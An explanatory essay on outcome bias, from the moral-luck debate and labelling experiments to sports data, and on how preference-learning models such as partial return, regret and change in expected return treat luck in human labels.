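Some people think results should count even when they reveal nothing and improve no one's incentives. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel opened the modern debate in 1976 with two papers, both called *Moral Luck*. Nagel describes a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he has been just as negligent but has much less to reproach himself for. Most people would also judge him more harshly in the first case. Yet they tend to agree that nobody deserves blame for what they can't control, and the driver couldn't control whether a child ran out.

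Nagel argues that if we discount everything a person doesn't control, including character and circumstances, almost nothing remains to judge, but he doesn't say which of these judgments is correct. Williams imagines a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We would try to console him, but we would also think something was wrong with him if he felt no worse than a bystander. Williams calls the driver's regret *agent-regret*, and it doesn't imply that the driver chose badly.

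In *Luck and Desert* (1986), Norvin Richards offers a way to keep both judgments. He argues that harm affects what we can tell about how much blame a person deserves, but not how much they deserve. Moral luck is then a question of inference again, and if we knew everything about how two drivers had behaved, the harm would give us no reason to treat them differently.

Liability also serves to compensate victims. An injured family needs money for its losses, and it may be fairer for the negligent driver to pay than for the family or the public. An equally negligent driver who hit nobody caused no losses to compensate. A court can order only the first driver to pay while rating both decisions the same, so the difference in liability is no reason to rate the lucky driver's decision higher.

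### What people think they should do

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their first experiment whether outcomes should count when judging a decision. One was unsure. The other seven said no, but still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but their ratings favored good outcomes by 0.29, 0.43, 0.71 and 1.43 points. The average of these gaps is about the same as the 0.70 for all 20 students.

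In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey asked all 33 students in writing whether the outcome should count. Four said it should count both for judging the decision and for predicting the physician's competence. Some students there and in a pilot study argued that a good outcome shows the physician "has good luck with his decisions," as if luck were a lasting skill, or that the outcome matters most when a life is at stake. Others relied on the rule that a result shows how well somebody decided. Baron and Hershey call this "a generally good rule," but they had designed the cases so that it wouldn't apply.

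The answers in 2023 were almost the reverse. Aiyer and colleagues asked people whether they should take the outcome into account, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The average ranged from 4.13 among people who had read about a physician's failed operation to 4.49 among those who had read about a successful one. Only 44 people, about 6%, answered 1 or 2.

The setting may explain part of the difference. The 1988 students had just rated the same decisions with both endings, which makes it easy to see that the ending is irrelevant. People in 2023 saw only one ending, and Aiyer and colleagues suggest that having to say whether the operation had succeeded may have prompted some of them to take the result into account. The question about outcomes also always came after the rating, so some people may have been defending the rating they had already given. Others may have read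 "the outcome" as the benefits and risks of the operation, which should count.

The result seems to have influenced people's answers. Their agreement that outcomes should count averaged 4.44 after a success and 4.20 after a failure, but someone with a settled view should give the same answer after either. These figures are therefore poor evidence of what people would say if asked before seeing any result.

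The 44 people who said outcomes shouldn't count still rated the decision 1.71 on average after a success and 0.96 after a failure. This gap of 0.75 points is smaller than the 1.11 for the whole sample, but with so few people the true difference could be much smaller or larger. These people made an error by their own standard, but the majority did not, because they thought outcomes should count and rated accordingly. Any argument that the majority was wrong has to rely on the likelihood ratio of 1, and they can answer it only by showing that the story left something out.

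### How much the judge really knows

Sanchirico disagrees with Baron and Hershey about how often a judge has all the relevant information, and about whether even the students in the 1988 experiments had it.

Sanchirico doubts that the students knew as much as the people they were judging. The students had the death rate for an average patient, but a physician would also know about the particular patient and have years of training to draw on. He raises a stranger objection to the card experiment. Students who didn't understand the probabilities could reasonably suspect that the classmate did, and so treat winning as a sign that the classmate knew something they didn't. He accepts that the controls look adequate for the roulette gambles (though his footnote appears to give the wrong experiment number), but he still worries that students may have called a choice "good" partly because it turned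 out well.

Baron and Hershey anticipated most of this. Students who said that outcomes were irrelevant evidently understood that the question was about the decision, but they still showed the bias. Baron and Hershey also allow that judges may not believe the decision maker knew only what the story states. They count the resulting judgment as biased unless the judge has a good reason for the disbelief. It is hard to settle by experiment whether a lifetime of dealing with physicians who know more than they say is a good reason.

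Baron and Hershey concede that, outside the laboratory, judging decisions too readily by their outcomes will usually do little harm. Their concern is with high-stakes cases, such as malpractice suits and elections. But Sanchirico thinks hidden knowledge is common in such lawsuits.

Whether a labeler can fairly treat an outcome as evidence depends on what the labeler knows. Suppose a labeler doesn't know that the exits are random when comparing the two vehicles that enter a tunnel. The labeler thinks each agent has an even chance of having learned which tunnels lead close to the destination, and expects an agent that has learned this to come out at the near exit 90% of the time and one that hasn't to do so 50% of the time. The labeler should then be 64% sure that the vehicle at the near exit has learned the tunnels but only 17% sure that the vehicle at the far exit has, so choosing the first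 vehicle is a fair inference. Once the labeler learns that the exits are random, both likelihood ratios become 1 and the fair answer is a tie.

The designer of a driving game can tell labelers about the exits. But when a robot clears a table, perhaps nobody knows how likely a particular grip on a glass is to hold, so a labeler who sees the glass fall learns something about the grip.

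## Two readings of a preference label: what happened or how well the agent chose

Suppose two clips show robots gripping a glass in the same way, but only one robot drops it. A labeler who picks the clip without the drop may mean only that it ended better, or may think that its robot handled the glass better. The program stores the same label in both cases.

The score that a preference model gives each segment reflects any assumption about which of these the labeler meant. In a segment σ of *T* steps, the agent starts in state $s_0$, takes action $a_0$, receives reward $r_0$ and arrives in state $s_1$, and so on until it reaches $s_T$. The segment's score is $f(\sigma)$. The preference models below differ only in $f$. They all use the same formula as before, the logistic rule, in which the labeler prefers segment 1 to segment 2 with probability $1/(1 + e^{-(f(\sigma_1) - f(\sigma_2))})$.

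### Judging by what happened

The simplest score is the partial return, which adds up the rewards in the segment:

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

Christiano and colleagues popularized this choice in 2017. They wrote the rule as $e^{f(\sigma_1)}$ divided by $e^{f(\sigma_1)} + e^{f(\sigma_2)}$, and dividing the top and bottom by $e^{f(\sigma_1)}$ gives the form above. They compared it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

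Their instructions to contractors fit the formula fairly well. Contractors had to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and judge only by what they saw in it. For Atari games, the instructions added that it didn't matter how the agent had got into its situation, for example whether it had more lives left. An agent that shoots an enemy ship counts as better than one that gets shot, and contractors weren't told to consider whether the hit came from skill or luck.

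According to *SP3O*, most later work has kept the partial return. Its main weakness is that it ignores everything after the clip ends. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall, but the clip stops before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The partial return subtracts points for the scrape but not for the coming crash, so it favors the car that is about to crash.

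The change in expected return corrects this by including what the first and last states are worth:

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0)$$

The score measures how much better or worse off the agent is at the end than it could have expected at the start. The car heading for the wall now scores badly, because its last state is worth much less than its first. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat this score as a separate preference model, in which people respond to expected outcomes rather than decisions.

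Comparing complete runs instead of short clips can make the two scores agree. No reward remains after a complete run ends, so $V^*(s_T)$ is zero, and if both runs began in the same state, $V^*(s_0)$ cancels out of the comparison. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates labels by comparing the total rewards of whole runs and describes these labels as following the change in expected return. However, a label on a long run gives less indication of which action made the difference, and the total reward still includes the effects of luck.

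A labeler may not know what a state is really worth. Marklund and Van Roy therefore use the labeler's own estimate. Their score is the bootstrapped return:

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + \hat{V}(s_T)$$

$\hat{V}(s_T)$ is what the labeler believes the agent will earn from the last state onward, and it can be wrong. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and the robot loses one point per move. One clip shows a single move to the left, toward the edge of the grid. The other shows two moves. The single move has the higher partial return because it loses only one point. But a person who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer the two-move clip, while a person who thinks the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, will prefer the single move. They have the same goal and disagree only about how the grid works.

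The bootstrapped return doesn't subtract the value of the first state, which can change how two clips compare, but only if they start in different places. In the driving game, suppose one vehicle starts 4 moves from the destination and wastes a move by driving into a house, which leaves it where it was. Another starts 24 moves away and takes a step in the right direction. Each loses a point for its move. If the labeler's estimates are correct, the bootstrapped returns are −1 + 46 = 45 for the first vehicle and −1 + 27 = 26 for the second, so the vehicle that wasted a move scores much higher. The changes in expected return are −1 and 0, so by that measure the vehicle that drove well scores higher.

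*SP3O* proposes another variation, which adds the rewards before the last action to an estimate of that action's value if the agent keeps behaving as it has. The labeler then needs some idea of how this agent will do, but not of how a perfect agent would do. Because the score stops at the last action, it leaves out any luck that follows. A clip that ends as a vehicle enters the tunnel gets the same score whichever exit comes next, but if the clip runs one move longer, the exit affects the score.

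### Judging by how well the agent chose

Regret ignores where the agent ended up, except as far as its choices made that place likely. It adds up what the agent lost at each step by not taking the best available action:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right], \qquad f(\sigma) = -\text{regret}(\sigma)$$

Each term is the gap in value between the best action and the one the agent took, so regret is never negative. The score has a minus sign because less regret is better. Both vehicles that enter the tunnel at the fork have a regret of 0, whichever exit they come out of. The vehicle on the road has a regret of 35 − 30 = 5.

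When Knox and colleagues proposed the regret model in 2022, one of their objections to partial return was that it can favor a bad decision with a lucky result, such as buying a lottery ticket that wins. They acknowledge that the regret model assumes labelers can tell good actions from bad ones, which is less likely when labelers have little expertise. The model also assumes that labelers prefer the better decision even when a worse one happened to turn out better, and research on the bypass case gives reason to doubt that they always will.

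Marklund and Van Roy concentrate on the first assumption. They point out that one reason to build AI systems is to make good decisions where people can't. In the treasure example, suppose a labeler wrongly believes that the robot can pass through the left edge and so prefers the single move to the left. An agent that knows the robot can't pass, and reads the label as a judgment of regret, will conclude that the left edge must offer a large reward. Reading the label as a judgment of bootstrapped return avoids this mistake, because it treats the labeler's choice as partly a matter of belief. But a labeler who scores clips by bootstrapped return will still favor a vehicle that is near the destination by luck.

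The change in expected return also assumes that labelers know what a state is worth under the best play. But labelers need to know more to judge regret, because $Q^*$ is an average over everything an action might have led to, including results that never appear on the screen, and they need to know the odds of those results. A labeler can compare the results of two vehicles coming out of a tunnel by seeing how far each one is from the destination, but to judge whether entering the tunnel was wise, the labeler also has to know where the other exits are and how likely each one is.

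Several later methods still model preferences using regret. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) trains an agent on preference labels by making the actions in preferred segments more probable, without first estimating a reward. It relies on a mathematical link between an action's regret and the probability that a well-trained agent would take it. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on that method.

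A labeler can reasonably answer either question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote a separate question for each preference model. For the partial return, they asked which path "has better immediate outcomes"; for the change in expected return, which path the labeler would "prefer to start with"; and for regret, which path "reflects better decision-making." Their neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", lets the labeler choose the criterion. They also suggest collecting more than one kind of label. Labels based on the partial return would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and labels based on regret would show that buying the ticket was a mistake. It is reasonable to prefer winning, but it is an error to program a system to treat that preference as evidence that buying the ticket was wise.

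### The difference between the two is luck

The change in expected return and regret look quite different, but a few lines of algebra connect them. The difference in value between the last state and the first is the sum of the changes at each step, because every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[ V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t) \right]$$

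Adding the rewards gives

$$\text{change in expected return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[ r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t) \right]$$

Now add $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ inside each bracket, subtract it again, and group the terms:

$$= -\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]}_{\text{regret}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[ r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]}_{\text{luck term}}$$

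The first sum depends only on the agent's choices and the situations in which it made them. The luck term adds up the luck of each step. By definition, $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the average of $r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$ over everything that can follow action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Luck therefore averages zero over many repetitions of the same action in the same state, but a labeler sees only one repetition.

Knox and colleagues made the same calculation in the opposite direction. They started with a formula equivalent to the negative of the change in expected return, and noticed that chance could make the best action look worse than a poor one. So they added the luck of each step, which cancels the effect of chance and leaves regret.

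Pan and Schölkopf derive a similar result for the total reward of a complete run, which they split into the value of the first state, skill and luck. They measure skill against the average result of a chosen way of acting, which doesn't have to be the best one. An agent can therefore have positive skill, whereas the best possible regret is zero.

Three clips from the fork in the driving game show how much the scores can differ. Each clip lasts two moves and starts at the fork, where $V^*$ is 35.

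| What the vehicle does | Partial return | Regret | Luck | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the tunnel, comes out 4 moves away, then wastes a move on a house | −2 | 1 | +10 | +9 |
| Enters the tunnel, comes out 24 moves away, then drives on correctly | −2 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Takes the road and keeps going | −2 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

In every row, the change in expected return equals luck minus regret. The partial return is the same for all three clips, since each vehicle was penalized for two moves and reached nothing. The second vehicle ranks first by regret because it made no mistakes, but last by change in expected return, behind one that wasted a move and one that took the wrong branch.

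Without chance, regret and the change in expected return agree. If an action can lead to only one next state and reward, then $r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$ is exactly $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$, and the luck term is zero at every step. Judging such a segment by its result is then the same as judging it by its choices, as long as the result includes the value of the last state.

This helps explain why researchers were slow to separate the two models. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) still uses the name "regret" for both, and notes that it can describe preferences about either outcomes or decisions. The human comparisons behind the 2022 proposal came from a game without chance, so they can't show whether people were judging outcomes or decisions.

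### A bad bet that pays off

A smaller example, adapted from a task in the 2022 paper by Knox and colleagues, lets us calculate how much luck matters to a label. An agent makes a single choice and the task then ends. The safe action always gives a reward of 0, while the risky action gives +8 or −10 with equal probability.

The risky action is worth (8 − 10) / 2 = −1 on average, so the safe action is better and $V^*$ at the start is 0. The regret of the risky action is 0 − (−1) = 1, whatever happens. Its luck is 8 − (−1) = +9 if it wins and −10 − (−1) = −9 if it loses. Every final state has a value of 0, because there is nothing more to earn.

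Suppose a labeler compares the safe action with a risky action that won. If the labeler judges by regret, the scores are 0 and −1, and the probability of choosing the safe segment is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0 - (-1))}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1}} \approx 73\%$$

If the labeler judges by the change in expected return, the scores are 0 and +8. The probability of choosing the risky segment is then $1/(1 + e^{-8})$, or about 99.97%. The partial return gives the same answer, because both segments start in the same state and end the task.

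The risky action loses just one point on average, so a labeler who judges by regret prefers the better choice only moderately often. A labeler who judges by results almost always prefers the worse choice, because luck affects the result much more than the mistake does.

Real labelers may fall somewhere between the two. One way to describe this is to give the luck term a weight *w*:

$$f_w(\sigma) = -\text{regret}(\sigma) + w \times \text{luck}(\sigma)$$

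The labeler judges only the quality of the decisions when *w* = 0 and only the results when *w* = 1. The weight is an illustration, and none of the papers discussed above proposes it. The closest model is one that Knox and colleagues tried, which has separate weights for the value of the first state, the partial return and the value of the last state. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give the partial return, and weights of −1, 1 and 1 give the change in expected return. But no weights give regret in a game with chance, because none of the three quantities includes the value of the action the agent took.

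Any *w* above 0 is outcome bias if the labeler knows the odds and means to judge the decision, but giving some weight to the result can be a fair inference if the labeler doesn't know the odds.

In the example, the risky segment that won scores −1 + 9*w*, and the safe segment scores 0. The risky one is the likelier winner whenever

$$-1 + 9w > 0, \quad \text{that is, whenever } w > \tfrac{1}{9}$$

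So a labeler can give 89% less weight to luck than someone who judges purely by results and still be as likely to choose the bad bet as the safe action.

| Weight on luck | Chance of choosing the risky segment if it won | Chance of choosing the risky segment if it lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% |
| 1/9 | 50% | 12% |
| 1/4 | 78% | 4% |
| 1/2 | 97% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 99.97% | 0.005% |

The percentages depend on the scale of the rewards. If every payment were ten times larger, the regret of the risky action would be 10, and a labeler with *w* = 0 would choose the safe segment almost every time. The threshold of 1/9 would not change, because it depends only on the ratio of regret to luck. More generally, if one segment contains no mistakes and no luck, a labeler will prefer a segment with a mistake more often than not once *w* exceeds that segment's regret divided by its luck. Small mistakes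 with large lucky gains are therefore the easiest to reward by accident.

Other comparisons have higher thresholds. At the fork, the vehicle that takes the road scores −5, and one that has just come out of the tunnel at the far exit scores −10*w*. The road, which is the wrong branch, becomes the likelier winner only if the labeler gives luck a weight *w* of more than 1/2.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for labeler error by assuming a 10% chance that a labeler answers at random, which changes a predicted probability *P* to 0.9*P* + 0.05. The predicted probability that the labeler prefers the winning bet to the safe action falls from 99.97% to about 95%. This adjustment keeps a single careless answer from having too much influence on the estimated reward. But it doesn't correct for outcome bias, because random answers are equally likely to favor either clip, while a labeler who gives weight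 to luck leans toward the luckier one.

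## Whether people reward luck they can see

If people use results only to infer what they couldn't observe, they should ignore luck once they can see both the choice and the odds. The students who judged roulette gambles in 1988 knew both and still counted the result, but they had no money at stake. In paid experiments, the evaluator learns what a real person chose and then decides how much that person earns. Sports records add cases in which professionals doing their ordinary jobs saw luck decide a result.

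### A dice game with nothing hidden

In *Understanding Outcome Bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) had 266 students at two American universities play a game in pairs. One student, the principal, started with $7 and one winning number, and won $6 more if a simulated six-sided die showed a winning number. The other student, the agent, started with $13 and could buy the principal up to four more winning numbers at 50 cents each. The principal saw how many the agent bought and could then pay to fine the agent. Every 25 cents the principal spent took $1 from the agent, up to $4. The students changed partners in each of 13 rounds, and one round picked at random determined their pay. Everyone had to pass a quiz on the rules first.

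The agent controls only how many numbers to buy, and the rest depends on a die roll. One group of 33 principals saw the roll before setting the fine, while another 33 saw it only afterwards.

In the group that saw the roll first, fines averaged about $1.50 after a loss and 50 cents after a win. Part of that gap arises because agents who bought more numbers won more often. Among agents who bought equally many numbers, a win reduced the fine by 67 cents. Buying one more number reduced it by 36 cents, so a lucky roll reduced the fine as much as buying 1.9 extra numbers. By these estimates, the expected fine was $1.27 for an agent who bought two numbers and lost, and $1.32 for an agent who bought none and won.

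Principals who hadn't seen the roll based their fines more on what the agent did, reducing the fine by 57 cents for each number the agent bought. The evidence for this difference is weak, because chance alone would produce one as large about 8% of the time, or 13% by a more cautious calculation. Accurate fines did some good, since agents who had bought fewer than four numbers bought 0.12 more in the next round for every dollar of the fine. Agents who had bought all four responded to a fine by buying fewer.

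Losing principals may have been annoyed, or have wanted to bring a richer agent down to their level. To check this, Brownback and Kuhn recruited 99 people online who had no stake in the die roll and less money than either player. They could pay 10 cents to take $1 from an agent. They fined agents 28 cents less after a win, and 20 cents less for each number the agent had bought. Brownback and Kuhn describe these third parties as just as biased as the principals, but a win reduced their fines by as much as buying 1.4 numbers did, compared with 1.9 for the principals, so by this measure their bias was somewhat smaller.

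Another 100 people, who didn't fine anyone, saw one round and guessed how many numbers the agent had bought on average over all 13, with a $1 bonus for coming within 0.1. Their guesses were 0.46 higher for each number the agent bought in that round, and 0.16 higher if the principal won. Since they already knew what the agent had bought, they could learn nothing more about the agent's habits from the die roll, but they still drew an inference from the result, and it cost them money.

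The results give a rough value for *w*, the weight on luck relative to decision quality. Each number an agent buys is worth $1 to the principal on average, because it adds a one-in-six chance of $6. A win instead of a loss is worth $6 of luck. For principals, then,

$$w = \frac{0.67 / 6}{0.36 / 1} \approx 0.31$$

| Who judged, and how | Effect of a win | Effect of one more number | A win counts as much as | *w* |
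|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principals, by fining | −$0.67 | −$0.36 | 1.9 numbers | 0.31 |
| Third parties, by fining | −$0.28 | −$0.20 | 1.4 numbers | 0.23 |
| Third parties, by guessing the agent's average | +0.16 numbers | +0.46 numbers | 0.3 numbers | 0.06 |

A dollar of luck therefore changed fines by less than a third as much as a dollar of expected winnings. Luck still mattered a great deal, because the die changed the principal's winnings by $6, while the agent could add at most $4 on average. This comparison assumes that people fined agents for the expected money lost. If they were also punishing stinginess, the figures apply less well to other decisions.

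The principals didn't regard the roll as a distraction. In another version, they could choose whether to see it before setting the fine. About 90% looked when it was free, and 30% still looked when it cost 25 cents. Agents seem to have anticipated the roll's effect on principals better than the principals themselves did. When agents controlled whether the principal saw the roll in time, they revealed 85% of wins but only 46% of losses.

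Findings from paid experiments differ. Brownback and Kuhn mention a 2003 experiment by McCabe and colleagues in which only intentions mattered. They also cite Gurdal and colleagues (2013), who found that outcomes had less influence when responding to them cost people more.

### Investing someone else's money

At a laboratory in Tilburg, in the Netherlands, 67 pairs of students played a game that was closer to workplace judgments than a dice game. One student in each pair was the principal, similar to a client, and the other was the agent, similar to a financial adviser. In each of five rounds, the agent divided the principal's 100 points between a safe asset that neither gained nor lost value and a risky one. The risky asset had one chance in three of gaining 250% and two chances in three of losing everything, for an average gain of about 17%. The principal could then reward the agent with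 up to 100 points from a separate payment, with each point worth one euro cent. The pairs stayed together, so principals had a reason to reward the choices they wanted to see again.

Principals who knew the result gave 28.8 points on average after the risky asset paid off and 10.5 after it failed. Principals who had to decide before learning the result gave about 19 points in either case. Success therefore raised the reward by about 10 points, and failure lowered it by about 8. The bypass studies could not separate these two effects.

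Principals who had just made money may have felt they should share it. But if rewards simply followed income, they should also have shrunk as losses grew, and the amount lost after a failure made no clear difference. An experiment in Heidelberg, Germany, replaced the monetary reward with a message. Clients told their adviser how cautiously to invest, the adviser chose an investment, and chance determined the return. The client then sent one of four messages, all free to send, ranging from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied" with the investment decision.

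On a scale where 0 is neutral, client satisfaction averaged 0.6 when the adviser followed the client's request and lost money, and 1.1 when the adviser ignored it and made money. After a loss, following the request raised satisfaction from −0.2 to 0.6, so clients cared about it. After a gain, it made no significant difference. Satisfied clients may not have thought the adviser chose well, and some of their messages may just have been friendly. In a separate questionnaire, though, 297 people answered one question about their satisfaction with the decision and another about their satisfaction with its outcome, and the outcome affected both answers.

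Some evaluators may reward luck on purpose. *Do Supervisors Reward Observable Luck?* (2022) reports an experiment in which supervisors rewarded luck they could see because they thought doing so was fair. They also punished bad luck more than they rewarded good luck. The Tilburg results lean slightly the other way, so it isn't clear which kind of luck has the larger effect.

People judge machines by results too. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 people pick out which of two pictures they had seen before, with advice from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. After each of 40 trials, participants learned whether their final answer was correct, then rated their trust in the aid. A wrong recommendation reduced trust more when the final answer was also wrong. With only two pictures, participants could tell that the aid had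 erred whether their own answer was right or wrong, so they learned nothing more about its advice from the final result. The result wasn't luck, however, because participants decided whether to follow the aid.

In most of these games, a better choice also wins more often. A harsher test would be a game in which the better choice usually looks worse. Suppose an agent picks one of two bets, and the same roll of a die settles both:

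| Roll | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $6.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 | $4.00 | $5.00 | $3.50 |
| Bet B | $0.50 | $1.50 | $2.50 | $3.50 | $4.50 | $5.50 | $3.00 |

Suppose an agent chooses between two bets on the roll of a die. Bet A offers the same prizes as Bet B with 50 cents added to each, so it is better on any sensible view. But the prizes fall on different rolls, and Bet B pays more on five rolls out of six. An evaluator who compares the two results will usually conclude that the agent should have taken Bet B. Loewenfeld (2025), in *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, describes a paid experiment of this kind, in which principals see the agent's choice and the results of both bets before deciding on a bonus. Loewenfeld uses the model behind the experiment to show that principals with outcome bias can end up paying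 agents to make the choice the principals like least.

### Shots that hit the post

In football (soccer), a shot that hits the goalpost may go in or bounce away, and the player has almost no control over which. In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) used such shots to isolate luck. They report in an article for The Conversation that they collected shots that hit a post or crossbar, of which 2,387 went in and 10,679 didn't. They compared goals with misses struck from within 45 centimeters of the same spot.

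The university where Page worked reported that scorers and non-scorers had performed equally well on average (UTS, 2019). But journalists and fans gave the scorers higher ratings, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next match.

The ratings are weaker evidence of outcome bias than they seem, because a journalist may mean to grade what the player contributed, and a lucky goal is still a contribution. The goal may also change how both teams play afterwards. Playing time is stronger evidence, because the coach is choosing for the next match, and Gauriot and Page found that a lucky goal didn't predict a better performance in it. Still, a coach may keep a scorer in the team to please the crowd or build the player's confidence.

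Lucky goals helped up-and-coming players more than established ones. We would expect this if coaches were using goals to learn about ability, since they know less about newcomers. But the inference would still be unsound, because a coach who saw the ball hit the post already knew how good the shot was. American Soccer Analysis' *Coaches Reward Goalscorers. But Should They?* found less evidence of such learning. Players who scored from a very good chance played 67 minutes in their next match, about 10% more than those who missed, and older players benefited as well as young ones. But scoring from such chances depends on finishing skill as well as luck, so this comparison doesn't isolate luck as well.

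*Skin Tone Penalties* (Woo-Mora and Kamel, 2026) draws on more than 76,000 shots in seven European leagues to compare those that landed just inside the goal frame with those that landed just outside. Scoring by this margin raised a player's match rating by 0.57 standard deviations. Most of these ratings come from an algorithm, and a formula that awards points for goals would produce an increase without anyone misjudging the player. But such a formula can't explain why the increase was 0.81 standard deviations for light-skinned players and 0.45 for dark-skinned ones. Journalists' ratings showed nearly the same pattern.

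Penalty shoot-outs offer a way to separate a team's result from its players' contribution to it. They decide knockout matches that end level, and earlier research suggests that the winner is unrelated to how well the teams played beforehand. Kausel, Ventura and Rodriguez (2019), in *Outcome bias in subjective ratings of performance*, examined reporters' ratings of 1,157 players in 43 such matches. The reporters had watched the players' performances, yet they gave higher ratings to those on the winning side, even those who took no part in the shoot-out. Some analyses compared the same player's ratings across matches, so stronger players winning more shoot-outs can't fully explain the gap. The main remaining doubt is whether shoot-out results really are unrelated to earlier play, since 43 matches are too few to rule out a small connection.

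### Narrow defeats and unlucky managers

A basketball team that loses by one point has usually played about as well as one that wins by one point. Yet *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) found that professional coaches in the United States changed their line-ups more often after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow. *For What It's Worth* (Van Ours, 2025) reports that Meier and colleagues later found the same pattern in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football. A coach knows the players well and has seen the whole game, so the final point adds very little to what the coach knows about how they played. But coaches also answer to owners and fans who dislike losing, and a new line-up is one way to show that they are doing something.

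Private ratings would be less open to that explanation than public decisions. Ferguson (2025), in *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?*, compared coaches' assessments of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses. Coaches rated players sharply lower after a narrow loss, and three times as many players lost their places as after a narrow win. The bias was stronger where objective measures of a player's performance were less complete. People who know less about a performance have more reason to rely on its result, so this pattern is some of the better field evidence that inference accounts for part of the effect.

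The dismissal of football managers allows a direct comparison between results and quality of play. Van Ours measured quality using *expected goals*, which adds up the chance that an average player would have scored from each shot, given its distance, angle and other details. This gave an estimate of how many league points each team deserved from its last three matches, which van Ours compared with the points it actually won. The data cover 264 dismissals in the top leagues of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

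In all five leagues, clubs were more likely to replace a manager who had won few points recently, even after allowing for the quality of play. Quality of play had a clear effect only in Germany. In England, the estimated effect of an actual point was nearly four times that of a deserved point, but in France and Germany the two were about equal. Of the 264 managers, 223 left after three matches in which their teams had won no more points than they deserved. If clubs had judged managers on quality of play alone, lucky and unlucky runs would have been about equally common before a departure.

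Expected goals treat every shooter as average, so a team that keeps scoring more than expected may have better finishers, in which case its results partly reflect skill. Clubs also have supporters and sponsors to satisfy. After a change of manager, teams that had been unlucky won 0.24 to 0.42 more points per match, which van Ours attributes to their luck returning to normal. A club may well credit the dismissal for this improvement.

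The evidence on betting is mixed. *When the league table lies* (Flepp, Merz and Franck, 2024) found that prices on a betting exchange, where gamblers bet their own money against one another, overrated teams whose results had been better than their play. But *Good Vibrations* (van Ours, 2025) tested bookmakers' odds on about 13,000 matches in the same five leagues and found almost no sign that recent results had distorted them. The clearest hint of a bias was in Spain, and it was weak. The paper also found that lucky results drew larger crowds in four leagues, though not in England, where matches often sell out. Larger crowds are weak evidence about judgment, since people may just enjoy watching a team that has been winning.

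There are many examples from business and politics, but they are less well controlled. Brownback and Kuhn cite studies in which company heads and elected politicians suffered for economic shocks they didn't cause. But a chief executive can prepare well or badly for a shock, so the damage may still be evidence about earlier decisions. Gauriot and Page cite a finding that young Dutch researchers who only just qualified for a grant were 50% more likely to become professors than those who only just missed it. The winners didn't publish more in the following years, but the grant may have helped them in other ways.

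### What is left of the inference defense

The dice game contradicts the claim that people use results only to infer what they can't observe. A defender of the claim could still appeal to habit. In everyday life people rarely see exactly what someone did, so they may keep treating results as clues even when they can see what the person did.

We can work out how strong the clue would have been if principals hadn't seen what the agent bought. About a third of agents bought two numbers, and the rest divided fairly evenly among none, one, three and four. An agent who buys *x* numbers gives the principal a (1 + *x*)/6 chance of winning. Weighting each possible purchase by its share *p*(*x*) of the agents and its chance of producing a win gives

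$$\text{expected purchase after a win} = \frac{\sum_x p(x)\, x\, (1+x)/6}{\sum_x p(x)\, (1+x)/6} \approx 2.6$$

The same calculation gives 1.4 after a loss. A principal who knew only the roll should have inferred that a winning agent had bought about 1.1 more numbers than a losing one. Principals who knew what the agent had bought set their fines as if the difference were 1.9. The lucky agents' discount was equivalent to 1.2 numbers even at the higher rate of 57 cents per number, which principals used when they hadn't seen the roll. The result should have had no effect once principals saw the choice, but its effect was at least as large as a fair inference would have produced with the choice hidden.

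Misunderstanding may explain some of this. Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance neglect in performance judgments*, gave 1,387 people in China and the United States examples such as predicting the sex of an unborn child, where guessing succeeds about half the time. Many underestimated how often a guess would be right, and even those who knew the rate often failed to compare the supposed expert's performance with it. A person can know the odds and still wrongly credit someone with skill for a result that chance would produce.

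The defense is stronger outside the laboratory, where evaluators seldom see everything. The coaches Ferguson studied relied more on results when they had poorer measures of performance, and a lucky goal helped newcomers more. Neither finding shows how much of the reaction was justified, because nobody knows how much the coaches should have learned from a win.

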